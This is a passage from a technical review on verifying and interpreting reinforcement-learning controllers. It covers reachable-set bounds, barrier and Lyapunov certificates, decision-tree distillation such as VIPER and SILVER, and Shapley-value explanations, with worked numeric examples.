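x − 0.1x = 0.9x and x + 0.1(1 − 2x) = 0.8x + 0.1

Over the whole starting range, these lines bound the next state to [0, 0.9], which is its exact range and proves the limit of 0.95. The line 0 also lies below the curve, but using it as the lower bound would only show that the next state is at most x, and so at most 1.0, which is too weak to prove the limit. CROWN, a widely used method, carries linear bounds like these through all the layers of a network.

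A verifier can also split the starting range and treat each piece separately. With ten equal pieces, even the simplest method works. On the piece from 0.9 to 1, u is at most −0.8, so the next state is at most 0.92, and the other pieces give lower values. But ten pieces for each of 12 numbers would make 10¹² boxes, so splitting works only if the verifier chooses carefully where to split.

Loose bounds also widen from step to step. Each time the simplest method repeats its calculation on its own result, the lower bound drops by 0.1. After ten steps the method gives [−1, 1], while the true states lie between 0 and about 0.55.

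Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, track how the action depends on the state throughout the calculation. They represent a set as a linear function plus an interval that covers what the linear part misses. For each control interval, they use CROWN to bound the network's action as a linear function of the state, and carry the state and action together through the equations of motion. Some earlier tools converted the set to plain ranges before passing it to the network, which loses this dependence, as the first calculation above did.

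This format requires the upper and lower lines to have the same slope, which makes the bounds somewhat less precise. In the example above, the curve lies between x − 0.5 and x, so the next state lies between 0.9x and 0.9x + 0.05. The upper bound is then 0.95, which only just meets the limit.

Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for a simulated swarm of six coupled quadrotors over 100 steps covering two seconds. This took 0.20 seconds on a graphics card for the swarm, whose state has 72 numbers, compared with 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor, whose state has 12. The resulting position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs, though sampling can only underestimate the true ranges.

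Longer runs were harder to analyze. With a horizon five times as long, 42% of the calculations for a single quadrotor's neural controller produced sets of infinite volume. Splitting the starting ranges of the critical angles reduced this to 24%. The neural controllers in this work learned to imitate an existing controller and follow a reference path, so the results do not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning.

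### Verifying learned network controllers with whiRL

Eliyahu and co-workers verified such policies in 2021 with a tool called whiRL. They applied it to three published reinforcement-learning controllers: one sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, one chooses the quality of streamed video, and one schedules jobs in a computing cluster.

whiRL combines a network verifier with model checking. Manganaris and colleagues describe model checking as exploring all possible executions of a discrete model and either confirming that every one meets the specification or returning one that breaks it. whiRL uses a bounded version, which covers a fixed number of steps, k. It places k copies of the network in a row, adds formulas that link each copy's input to the previous step, and asks the verifier for a run that breaks the requirement.

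The linking formulas are simple for a controller whose input is a record of recent measurements. If a controller that sets a sending rate receives the last ten measurements, its next input contains nine of them and one new one. The verifier can let the new measurement take any value within stated limits, so it needs no detailed model of internet traffic. A proof holds for any traffic within those limits. A counterexample may involve traffic that would never occur, so an engineer has to judge whether the counterexample is realistic.

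Some requirements concern events that must eventually happen. For example, a sender must not stay at its lowest rate forever while the network is idle. To find a violation, the verifier searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without the required event happening in between, because the system could repeat that loop forever. whiRL proved some of the requirements for the three systems and found concrete scenarios that violated others.

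If the verifier finds no violation in k steps, one could still occur at step k + 1. Each extra step also adds another copy of the network, so checking ten steps with a 100-unit network means analyzing 1,000 units. Amir and co-workers later added induction to whiRL, which can extend a proof to runs of any length if meeting the requirement over one stretch of steps guarantees meeting it over the next.

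### What a certificate has to satisfy

A certificate also lets a verifier check a single step instead of an unlimited number. One kind is the Lyapunov function V from the section on test oracles, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. For most controllers, these conditions hold only near the target, so verifiers look for a level ρ such that the conditions hold wherever V(x) ≤ ρ. If that region also lies inside the area the verifier checked, every run that starts in it stays there and converges to the target. A certificate normally covers only part of the region of attraction, which is the full set of starting states from which the controller reaches its target.

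A barrier certificate proves safety and does not require the system to settle anywhere. It is a function B that separates the unsafe states from those the system can reach. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions for a system that moves continuously:

- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
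- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B is falling wherever B(x) = 0

A run that starts safely would have to cross B = 0 to become unsafe, and the last condition prevents that. A system that moves in steps could jump over the boundary, so the last condition must instead require that every state with B ≤ 0 leads to a state with B ≤ 0.

For the one-number system above, suppose that states above 0.95 are unsafe and that x starts between 0 and 0.9. The function B(x) = x − 0.9 is a barrier certificate. It is positive at every unsafe state and at most zero at every starting state. From any state up to 0.9, the next state is at most 0.82, so B never becomes positive. This proves safety for all time, whereas a reachable set covers only the steps computed.

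A control barrier function is a weaker certificate. It proves that from every state in a region, some permitted action keeps the system in the region, but not that a trained policy chooses such an action. Engineers therefore mostly use it to correct actions during operation, which a later section covers.

### How a learner and a verifier find a certificate

For simple systems, engineers can derive certificates by hand or find polynomial ones by optimisation. For others, the usual approach is to train a second neural network as the certificate:

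1. The learner trains a candidate to meet the conditions on sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. If it proves that none exists, the candidate is a certificate.

The learner can adjust the controller at the same time, so that the two networks fit each other. The proof depends only on the verifier's last check, not on how the learner found the candidate.

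That check is necessary because a trained candidate can violate the conditions at points between its training samples. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 candidate barrier certificates for four small systems and showed that seven were invalid. Its method relies on a ReLU network being linear within each of many regions. The method finds one region that contains part of the boundary B = 0, moves from there to each neighbouring region that the boundary crosses, and checks the boundary condition in each.

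Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the learner and the verifier. They pass whole sets of states, rather than single states, through the candidate network and calculate a guaranteed bound on how badly any state in a set breaks a condition. The training loss is the sum of these bounds, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold. On 13 benchmark systems with two to nine state variables, the method succeeded with all ten random seeds and took between 0.5 and 19 seconds on average. On a system with eight variables, it took one second, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between learner and verifier, took 48 seconds and succeeded in only 80% of attempts. FOSSIL was faster on a few of the smaller systems. The benchmarks are plain equations of motion, and none contains a policy from reinforcement learning.

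### Certificates for policies that already exist

Training a controller together with its certificate doesn't help a team that already has a controller. For a policy from reinforcement learning, an obvious candidate for V is the expected future cost, which the training often estimates anyway. This candidate can fail because the discount factor γ lets the policy neglect later costs. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) illustrates this with the system x′ = 2x + u, where x′ is the next state, and a cost of x² + u² per step. When γ is below 1/3, the best policy applies so little control that the state does not return to zero.

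Above 1/3 the policy is stable, but that is hard to prove. A standard method, which adds a correction to the expected cost, proves stability only for γ above 0.81. Long and colleagues lower this to 0.62 with a generalised Lyapunov function, which may rise for a step or two as long as a weighted average over the next M steps is lower than the current value:

(1/M) Σ σᵢ V(xᵢ) < V(x)

Here xᵢ is the state i steps later, and the weights σᵢ must average at least 1. Suppose V is 10 now, 12 after one step and 6 after two. An ordinary Lyapunov function cannot rise from 10 to 12. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, however, the average is (0.4 × 12 + 1.6 × 6)/2 = 7.2, which is below 10, so the generalised condition holds. Considering more steps brings the provable limit closer to the true limit of 1/3.

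The relaxed condition suits tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, where a weak motor must rock the pendulum back and forth to get it to the top. Long and colleagues took trained policies for this task and for swinging up a pole on a cart, and added a neural correction to each policy's learned value function. They then tested the condition by looking 15 or 20 steps ahead. It held in all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart and pole.

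They describe this as certifying stability, but they checked the condition only on sampled states. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, it could still fail in up to 0.03% of the pendulum's states. They also left out a small ball around the target, because these policies often settle near the target rather than exactly at it.

Long and colleagues obtained proofs when they trained the controller and certificate together. They used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines CROWN's bounds with splitting, on three systems described by up to six numbers. For a pendulum, looking three steps ahead roughly doubled the size of the proven region, from 43 to 90. For a simplified quadrotor, the region grew by only 10%. Verification took longer with more steps. Under the generalised condition, a run may leave the proven region for a while before it converges, so the proof doesn't show that the system stays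 inside the region.

### The study of 39 policies

*Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar, November 2026) covers many more trained policies, 48 in total, each trained to turn or move an object to a goal. The study used four training algorithms, with three random seeds each, for each of four tasks: rotation in a plane, rotation in space, position and orientation together in a plane, and position and orientation together in space.

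Before looking for a certificate, they subtracted a constant from each policy's output so that the output was zero at the goal. They then tested whether small deviations from the goal died out. Nine policies failed this test, including all six that two of the algorithms had produced for the hardest task. Those six had learned to settle near the goal without reaching it, and the goal was unstable after the subtraction. The method gives no region for such policies, even if their returns are high.

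For the other 39, they used the sum of all future squared distances to the goal as V. If d is the current distance, then

V(x) = d² + V(next state)

so V falls by exactly d² at every step. A network can learn V from this equation using single steps, without simulating long runs. Close to the goal the fall is too small to learn reliably, so the researchers calculated V there from the Lyapunov equation for a linear approximation of the closed loop.

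For 31 of the 39 policies, using the squared distance to the goal as V gave a region that filled the entire area under study, so the learned function was unnecessary. For the other eight, the learned function gave a larger region than the squared distance did.

The learned function helped more when the actuators were faulty. The researchers simulated motors that pushed too hard, too weakly, or along rotated axes, and selected 55 cases in which simple functions left out part of the region. The learned function gave a larger region than both simple ones in all 55. In 21 of the 32 cases with rotated axes, the region from before the fault no longer met the conditions. The policy still reached the goal from every sampled start in those old regions, so the fault had invalidated only the evidence for it. The researchers could replace that evidence without retraining the policy.

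Only the results for rotation in a plane are proofs. The state in that task is a single angle, and Tariq and colleagues verified all 11 closed loops with interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower bounds through every calculation, including rounding errors. For the other tasks, they sampled states and searched for violations. They then drew a million fresh points for each closed loop and found no violation inside the region in 93 of 94 cases. They note that this limits how common violations can be but does not rule them out.

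### Proofs about random environments

If random events affect the system, the useful question is often how likely a failure is. Probabilistic model checking calculates this exactly for a model with a limited number of states and known probabilities. Suppose an inspection robot is in a corridor. Every minute it reaches its dock with a probability of 90%, stays in the corridor with 8% and falls down the stairs with 2%. The probability p that it ever falls satisfies

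p = 0.02 + 0.08p

so p = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. A larger model has one such equation for each state. Tools such as PRISM and Storm build and solve these equations, and can also find the highest and lowest probability that any policy could achieve.

The answer has no sampling error, but its accuracy depends on the probabilities in the model. If the robot really has a 4% chance of falling and an 88% chance of docking each minute, its risk is 4.3%. The number of states also limits the method. With the grid from the first section, even cart-pole would need 100 million equations. A coarser grid needs fewer, but each cell then mixes states with different risks, so a sound tool has to calculate bounds instead of a single probability.

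Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, need no model. They run the controller M times for T steps each and measure the average change in a Lyapunov function. If the function falls by a sufficient margin on average, and T is large enough, their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the system is stable, meaning that the average squared distance from the target tends to zero. The bound approaches 1 as M and T grow.

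Using more runs reduces one source of error, the chance that the sampled runs were unusually good. For example, if the relevant constants are all 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, this chance is at most 11% with 1,000 runs and 1.2% with 2,000.

The difference between the first T steps and the system's long-term behaviour depends on T, the length of the runs. The theorem assumes that this difference shrinks at least as fast as a certain power of T, with an exponent that depends on the system. With the same constants, an exponent of −0.5 requires 1,600 steps, while −0.1 requires about 10¹⁶. Nobody can determine the exponent from a limited set of runs, so the guarantee depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. The definition of stability also excludes a system that wind gusts keep pushing away from its target, because its average distance from the target never reaches zero.

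### How far the methods scale

The table compares recent results. Size is the number of values in the state.

| Work | Subject | Size | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Chou | Reachable sets for six quadrotors over two seconds | 72 | 0.2 seconds | Proof |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Barrier certificates for plain equations of motion | 2–9 | 0.5–19 seconds | Proof |
| Long and colleagues | Controllers trained together with their certificates | up to 6 | longer with more steps | Proof |
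| Long and colleagues | Policies trained beforehand | 2 and 4 | – | Samples |
| Tariq and colleagues | Policies trained beforehand, rotation in a plane | 1 | – | Proof |
| Tariq and colleagues | Policies trained beforehand, with actuator faults | 3 and 6 | 2.5–6.7 hours | Samples and search |

The table's only proofs about policies already trained by ordinary reinforcement learning are for a single angle, and none are for larger systems. whiRL's proofs also concern policies trained beforehand, but their environments involved little more than shifting a list of measurements.

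Checking a certificate gets harder with the size of its network as well as the number of values in the state. When Ren and colleagues checked certificates for a system with six state values, enlarging the network from two layers of 8 units to two layers of 12 multiplied the running time by about 90.

Looser bounds that are quick to compute make it possible to verify larger networks. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into small regions and calculate linear bounds on the certificate and its slope in each. Where the bounds are too loose to show whether the certificate is valid, they split the region and calculate new ones. Verifying one certificate with two layers of 64 units took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for a solver that works with the exact formulas.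 They also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in under two and a half minutes, while the exact solver ran out of time. The hardest of their six problems required three million regions and took 36 minutes.

Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from weaker guarantees that scale better, such as a proof that a property holds with high probability for a short time. Replacing the network with something simpler, such as a small decision tree, also makes proofs easier. The next section covers this approach.

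### The model and the machine

The main objection to all closed-loop proofs is that they are about a model. The real machine has friction, delays and worn parts that the equations leave out, so a controller with a correct proof can still crash. Tariq and colleagues, for example, assume that the object moves by exactly the amount the policy commands at each step. They tested two policies on a simulated satellite and a simulated underwater vehicle, where lower-level controllers carried out the commands less exactly. None of the 200 runs on each vehicle left its region. But both tests were simulations without outside disturbances.

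Defenders of proofs reply that a model can include a disturbance of any value up to a stated size. In the one-number example, let the next state be x + 0.1u + w, where w is anything between −0.04 and 0.04. The reachable set grows from [0, 0.9] to [−0.04, 0.94], which is still within the limit of 0.95. The barrier certificate B(x) = x − 0.9 allows an even larger disturbance. The next state was at most 0.82 without disturbances, so the system stays at or below 0.9 forever even if w is as large as 0.08 at every step. The proof holds regardless of what causes the disturbance or how often it occurs.

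The same example shows why an engineer has to check every limit that matters. This controller does nothing when x is below 0.5, so a steady push of −0.04 would move the state from 0 to −1 in 25 steps. The proof about the upper limit does not rule this out.

The proof applies to the real machine if the bound on the disturbance is correct, which only measurements can support. Suppose engineers measure 1,000 independent disturbances and all are within the bound. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of disturbances could still exceed it. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, that could mean about one every seven seconds. Engineers can choose a wider bound, but this enlarges the reachable set, and the proof may then fail even if the controller is safe.

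Shen and Chou face this problem because some of their models are neural networks trained on data. They ran their planner on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, and state that the guarantees hold for the learned model. They suggest adding error bounds from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set a range that will contain a new error with a chosen probability. The combined guarantee would then be probabilistic, even though the reachable-set calculation is exact about what it covers.

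A proof therefore protects best against mistakes in the controller's decisions, because it covers every decision the controller can make within the model, including those that no test would reach. It does not protect against anything the model omits, such as the ambulances missing from the driving simulator in the previous section. Tests on the real machine can reveal such omissions, but they cover far fewer cases.

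The proof also applies only to the weights the verifier examined. If a fault or an update changes the closed loop, someone has to repeat the calculation. Tariq and colleagues needed between 2.5 and 6.7 hours on two processor threads for each faulty system whose certificate they trained or refitted. That delay is acceptable after an occasional repair, but a controller that updates itself every few minutes would change many times before the calculation finished.

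## Decision trees and programs in place of neural networks

A decision tree is a flow chart of comparisons. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold, for instance whether the pole leans more than 2 degrees to the right, and each path ends in a leaf that specifies an action. People can read a small tree, and a verifier can treat each leaf as a simple region of states with one known action. Training a tree by trial and error is difficult because a slight change to a threshold usually changes no action, so the training program gets no information about which way to adjust it. Many methods therefore train a network first and then fit a tree to it.

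### How VIPER fits a tree to a network

The obvious approach is to record the network's episodes and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree will make some mistakes, which lead to states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), collects examples from the tree's own episodes:

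1. Run the network for several episodes and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree for several episodes. For every state it reaches, query the network for the action it would have chosen there, and add the pair to the examples.
4. Draw a new training set from all the examples, picking a state more often if a wrong action there costs more. Fit a new tree to this set.
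5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Collecting examples this way comes from an earlier method called DAgger. VIPER adds the weighting, which applies to the first tree as well:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V and Q are the network's value functions, so the weight is the return lost by taking the worst action once. If the expected return in one cart-pole state is 90 after a push to the right and 88 after a push to the left, the weight is 2. If the returns in another state are 90 and 10, the weight is 80, and VIPER samples that state 40 times as often. The tree can then use more of its comparisons on states where the choice of action greatly affects the return.

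On the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of the screen image, VIPER needed a decision tree with 769 nodes to win every point, while DAgger needed one with 7,967. For five states, Bastani and colleagues also calculated how far the inputs could move before the VIPER tree changed its action, which took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, the network verifier from the previous section, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of these states with a network trained for the same game, and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

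### Reading and proving things about a cart-pole tree

This small tree, written by hand as an illustration, has three comparisons and four leaves:

- If the pole leans more than 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) to the right, push right.
- Otherwise, if it leans more than 0.03 radians to the left, push left.
- Otherwise, push right if the pole is rotating to the right, and left if not.

A reader can find a weakness in the tree's first line. If the pole leans 2 degrees to the right but is already swinging back quickly, the tree still pushes right, which makes the pole swing back even faster.

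The tree also makes some proofs easier because it ignores the cart's position and velocity, and neither affects how the pole moves on a frictionless track. A proof about the pole's angle therefore covers two variables instead of four, or 10,000 grid cells instead of 100 million. Proving that the cart stays on the track still requires all four variables.

Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for cart-pole had a single comparison. It kept the pole up for all 200 steps while moving the cart to the right. A solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays within its limit from every starting state in the usual range, but the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

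They then tried to prove that a balancing controller settles at the upright position. Although the network and its tree both had perfect scores, neither settled there, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole up. So the researchers fitted another tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, to a conventional controller. They proved, again using approximated physics, that this tree is stable from any start in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero, a smaller range than cart-pole's usual 0.05.

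### Replacing the network or describing it

A team can deploy the tree, or it can deploy the network and use the tree to describe it. The choice matters because the two can behave differently even when both do perfectly in tests. In Bastani and colleagues' simplified Pong, a paddle returns a ball that bounces off three walls, and both the network and a 31-node tree had perfect test scores. A solver then found a start near the edge of the screen from which the tree makes the paddle oscillate, so it may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, though the researchers could not rule out other faults in the network.

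They repaired the tree by adding one comparison at the top, and proved that the new tree never loses. The proof covers the controller in use if a team deploys the repaired tree, as far as the model of the game is right, but it doesn't show whether the network ever loses. Extending the proof to the network would require verifying that the network chooses the same action as the tree in every state the proof relies on.

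### Why high fidelity may not be enough

Researchers usually measure how well a tree describes a network by its fidelity, the share of states in which the two choose the same action. If disagreements are independent, a tree with 99% fidelity has only a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of agreeing with the network throughout a 200-step episode. At 99.9% fidelity, the chance is 82%.

Real disagreements between the tree and the network are seldom independent. At 99% fidelity over 200-step episodes, the two agree throughout 90% of episodes if the disagreements all fall in one episode in ten, with 20 in each, but throughout none if every episode has exactly two. A fidelity score based only on the network's episodes also leaves out states that the tree may enter after the first disagreement but the network would have avoided.

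Fidelity also gives harmless and disastrous disagreements equal weight. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the best policy walks left and steps through a door just before the end. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but collects nearly the same reward by reaching the other end. Bastani and colleagues also prove that the return lost by switching from the network to the tree is, on average, the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the tree's episode, where a is the tree's action, so a disagreement matters only to the extent that it lowers the return.

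### SILVER and its study of readers

SILVER produces formulas as well as trees. In its original version, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, calculate how much each input contributed to the network's action in each state. They group states with similar contributions, find states on the border between two groups, and fit a linear formula to them. For one cart-pole network, the result amounts to pushing right whenever

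0.193x + 0.523v + θ + ω > 0.0014

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. A reader might take the positive weight on x for a mistake, because it favours pushing right when the cart is already too far right. In fact, a push to the right tips the pole to the left, and the cart then moves left to catch it. The formula is short, but understanding it takes some physics.

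This formula and those for two other networks scored the full 500 in ten test episodes. Ten episodes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the calculation in the section on failure rates.

The original method handles only two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend it to more than two by querying the network for its action in each border state. They applied it to the video games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. One formula had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly. A tree with a fidelity of only 54.7% scored higher than its network, so it might be a good replacement for the network even though it describes the network poorly.

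Qian and Zhao also ran a study with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, participants saw a decision tree and a state from Ms. Pac-Man, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response times, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The tree's inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network had computed from the screen, and nobody knows what they mean. One comparison is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Anyone who can compare two numbers can answer correctly without learning anything about the game, so the accuracy score measures whether people can follow the tree, not whether they understand the network. The tree also still needs a network to produce its inputs, so part of the controller remains unreadable. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack meaning and that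 they tested only one tree in one game.

### Trees and programs without an imitation step

A small tree that imitates a network may use its few leaves to copy choices that hardly affect the return. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches directly for the tree with the highest return. The method needs a finite list of states with known transition probabilities. It alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current tree and finding the best tree given those values. It solves each step exactly, but this does not prove that the final tree is the best possible. An earlier method, OMDT, gives the whole problem to a solver at once, but Xiong and colleagues report that it was practical only up to about 1,000 to 10,000 states.

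*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method for training decision-tree policies. The tree chooses actions using ordinary yes-or-no comparisons, but SYMPOL treats them as smooth functions when calculating how to adjust their thresholds. A neural network estimates values during training but is not part of the finished policy.

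In one test, an agent had to cross a grid with lava to reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but its decision tree had no comparison that checked for the goal. The agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree did check for the goal. A tester could have found this fault by moving the goal, but would have had to think of that test first.

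Short programs can also replace neural networks. Verma and co-workers define a small programming language, train a network, and search for a program that behaves like the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a tool, INTERPRETER, that turns networks into programs an engineer can edit.

### Whether readable policies have to perform worse

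The table compares trees with networks on the same task. The results for trees with up to 1,024 leaves come from Ringer and Tokic's *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026). Those for directly trained trees come from Marton and colleagues, whose trees averaged about 50 nodes across all their tasks.

| Task | Type of tree | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
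| Cart-pole | Fitted, up to 1,024 leaves | 500 | 488 |
| Cart-pole | Trained directly | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | Fitted, up to 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander | Trained directly | 241 | −57 |
| Two-legged walker | Fitted, up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | Fitted, up to 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Half-cheetah | VIPER, 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |

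Some researchers argue that controllers can be made readable without losing performance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, report that sets of rules matched or beat three standard algorithms in seven classic environments. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled neural networks into simpler policies and found that a more readable policy does not necessarily perform worse.

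Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. SILVER's cart-pole formula separates pushing left from pushing right with one slanted boundary. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this boundary with a series of steps, and each step needs another leaf. Robots with continuous motor commands are even harder for trees to control, because each leaf usually holds one fixed command. Trees do better when the inputs are categories, such as whether the next square is lava. On one such grid, Marton and colleagues' tree scored 0.95 and their network 0.76.

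How well a tree compares with its network also depends on how good the network is. The tree that beat its network on lunar lander had to beat a score of 149, while Marton and colleagues' network reached 241. VIPER's half-cheetah tree scored only 4% below its network, but that network scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's.

For the running and walking robots, the evidence so far suggests that small trees perform worse than neural networks. However, better small trees may exist that these methods failed to find. An exact search could determine whether they do, but only for problems with few enough states.

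### When a tree is too large to read

Following one decision is much easier than checking a whole policy. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a single decision takes ten comparisons. Reading every leaf at one minute each would take 17 hours, and reading VIPER's half-cheetah tree, with 4,879 leaves, would take 81 hours. A computer can check trees that are too large for a person to check, as one did with the 769-node tree for Pong.

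Researchers have not agreed on how large a decision tree can be and still be readable. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits trees to 16 leaves. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but they did not test this measure on people, and they note that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one. Kohler and colleagues note that testing readability on people is costly.

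Ringer and Tokic also shrink trees after fitting them. Their program counts how often episodes visit each node, removes the least visited nodes, and reruns the policy. If the return drops too far, the program restores those nodes and tries removing fewer. This cut a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss. On lunar lander with continuous thrust, going from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average return from 237 to 206.

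Pruning by visits can make a policy less safe, because ordinary episodes seldom reach the branches that handle rare emergencies. Rerunning the policy protects such a branch only if the emergency occurs in the reruns. If it occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a check with 100 episodes will miss it 99% of the time, and the smaller tree will appear just as good.

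## Explanations of trained networks and tests of their accuracy

A team that keeps its neural network can investigate narrower questions, such as which inputs led to a particular action, even though it can't read the whole policy as it might read a small decision tree. Different explanation methods are designed for different questions, so two correct explanations of one decision can look contradictory.

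### A car at two junctions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives a driving example small enough to work out by hand. A car passes two junctions on the way to its destination, each with a sign that shows an arrow and a distance. At junction 1 the sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the car turns right. A left turn would have been just as good, because both routes are equally long. At junction 2 the sign shows a left arrow and 2 miles, and the car turns left. A right turn there would take it off the map and end the episode. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from junction 1 and 9 from junction 2. Suppose the car's network follows the arrow and ignores the distance.

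### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the input picture that is brightest where a change would most affect the network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes four ways to make one. A program can calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, or measure how the output changes when it blurs one small region at a time or paints over whole objects with the background colour. It can also display the attention weights that some networks compute to control how much each part of the picture contributes.

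A map of the car's camera image should highlight the arrow at both junctions, but it would not show which way the car would have turned if the arrow had been different, or whether the turn mattered. Blurred and painted pictures are also unlike any that the game or camera produces, so the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament of 100, and winning a vote takes a majority. Any two parties can win together and none can win alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third, despite the difference in seats. When Shapley values are used to explain a controller, the players are its input features, and the result might be the probability of the action it took.

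Let v(C) be the result when only the features in a set C are known. With n features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)!/n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum covers every set C that leaves out feature i. The last bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins C, and the factor in front averages over all the orders in which the features could join. Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the whole difference, and interchangeable players must receive equal shares.

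With two features there are only two orders, so

φ(arrow) = ½[v(arrow) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(both) − v(distance)]

Calculating v requires an assumption about what the car would do with part of the sign hidden. Beechey and colleagues average the car's choices over all the states that match the visible part, weighted by how often the car visits them. A right arrow and a distance of 10 miles each occur only at junction 1, so either one identifies the junction, and v(arrow), v(distance) and v(both) are all 1. With the whole sign hidden, the car could be at either junction, so its probability of turning right is 0.5. The arrow's share is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25. The distance also gets 0.25, even though the network ignores it.

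Another convention fills in the hidden part at random, regardless of what is visible. Hiding the arrow then gives v(distance) = 0.5, so the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. This correctly shows that the network uses only the arrow, but the calculation includes signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. A trained network's response to an impossible input may be meaningless, so Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over states that do occur. Interpreting a Shapley value requires knowing which convention produced it.

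They also separate behaviour, outcome and prediction, which earlier work often confused. Behaviour is the action the controller takes, the outcome is the return it then receives, and a prediction is an estimate of that return.

At junction 1, hiding the sign can change the turn but not the return, which is 8 by either route, so each feature contributes 0 to the outcome. A forecaster who can't see the sign would predict 8.5, the average for the two junctions. Seeing either feature lowers the prediction to 8, so each contributes −0.25 to it. The same arrow therefore has a positive, a zero and a negative Shapley value at the same junction, and all three are correct. At junction 2, a car that can't see the sign turns at random and earns 4 on average instead of 9, so each feature contributes 2.5 to the outcome.

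Exact Shapley values require v for every subset of the features. Cart-pole's four inputs have 16 subsets, but 66 inputs would have about 7 × 10¹⁹. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore train networks to estimate both v and the shares. They prove that the estimates are exact if the networks learn their task perfectly. In practice networks learn it imperfectly, so someone has to check the learned explanation as well. If the controller keeps learning, these networks have to keep learning too.

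### Rewards, alternatives and key moments

Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts and estimates a separate value for each, so that Q(s, a) is the sum of the parts' values. Juozapaitis and co-workers used this in 2019 to explain a choice by the parts in which it has a higher value than the alternative. At junction 2, a left turn is worth −1 for the turn and +10 for arriving, while a right turn is worth −1 and 0, so arriving accounts for the whole difference. At junction 1, both turns are worth −2 and +10, so the method gives no reason for turning right. The method works only if a designer can split the reward into meaningful parts.

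A counterfactual state is a situation altered so that the controller would act differently. Olson and colleagues trained a network to generate such states for Atari games. A tester can run the controller on a generated state to check whether its action changes, but many different alterations may change the action, and the generated one may be impossible or irrelevant.

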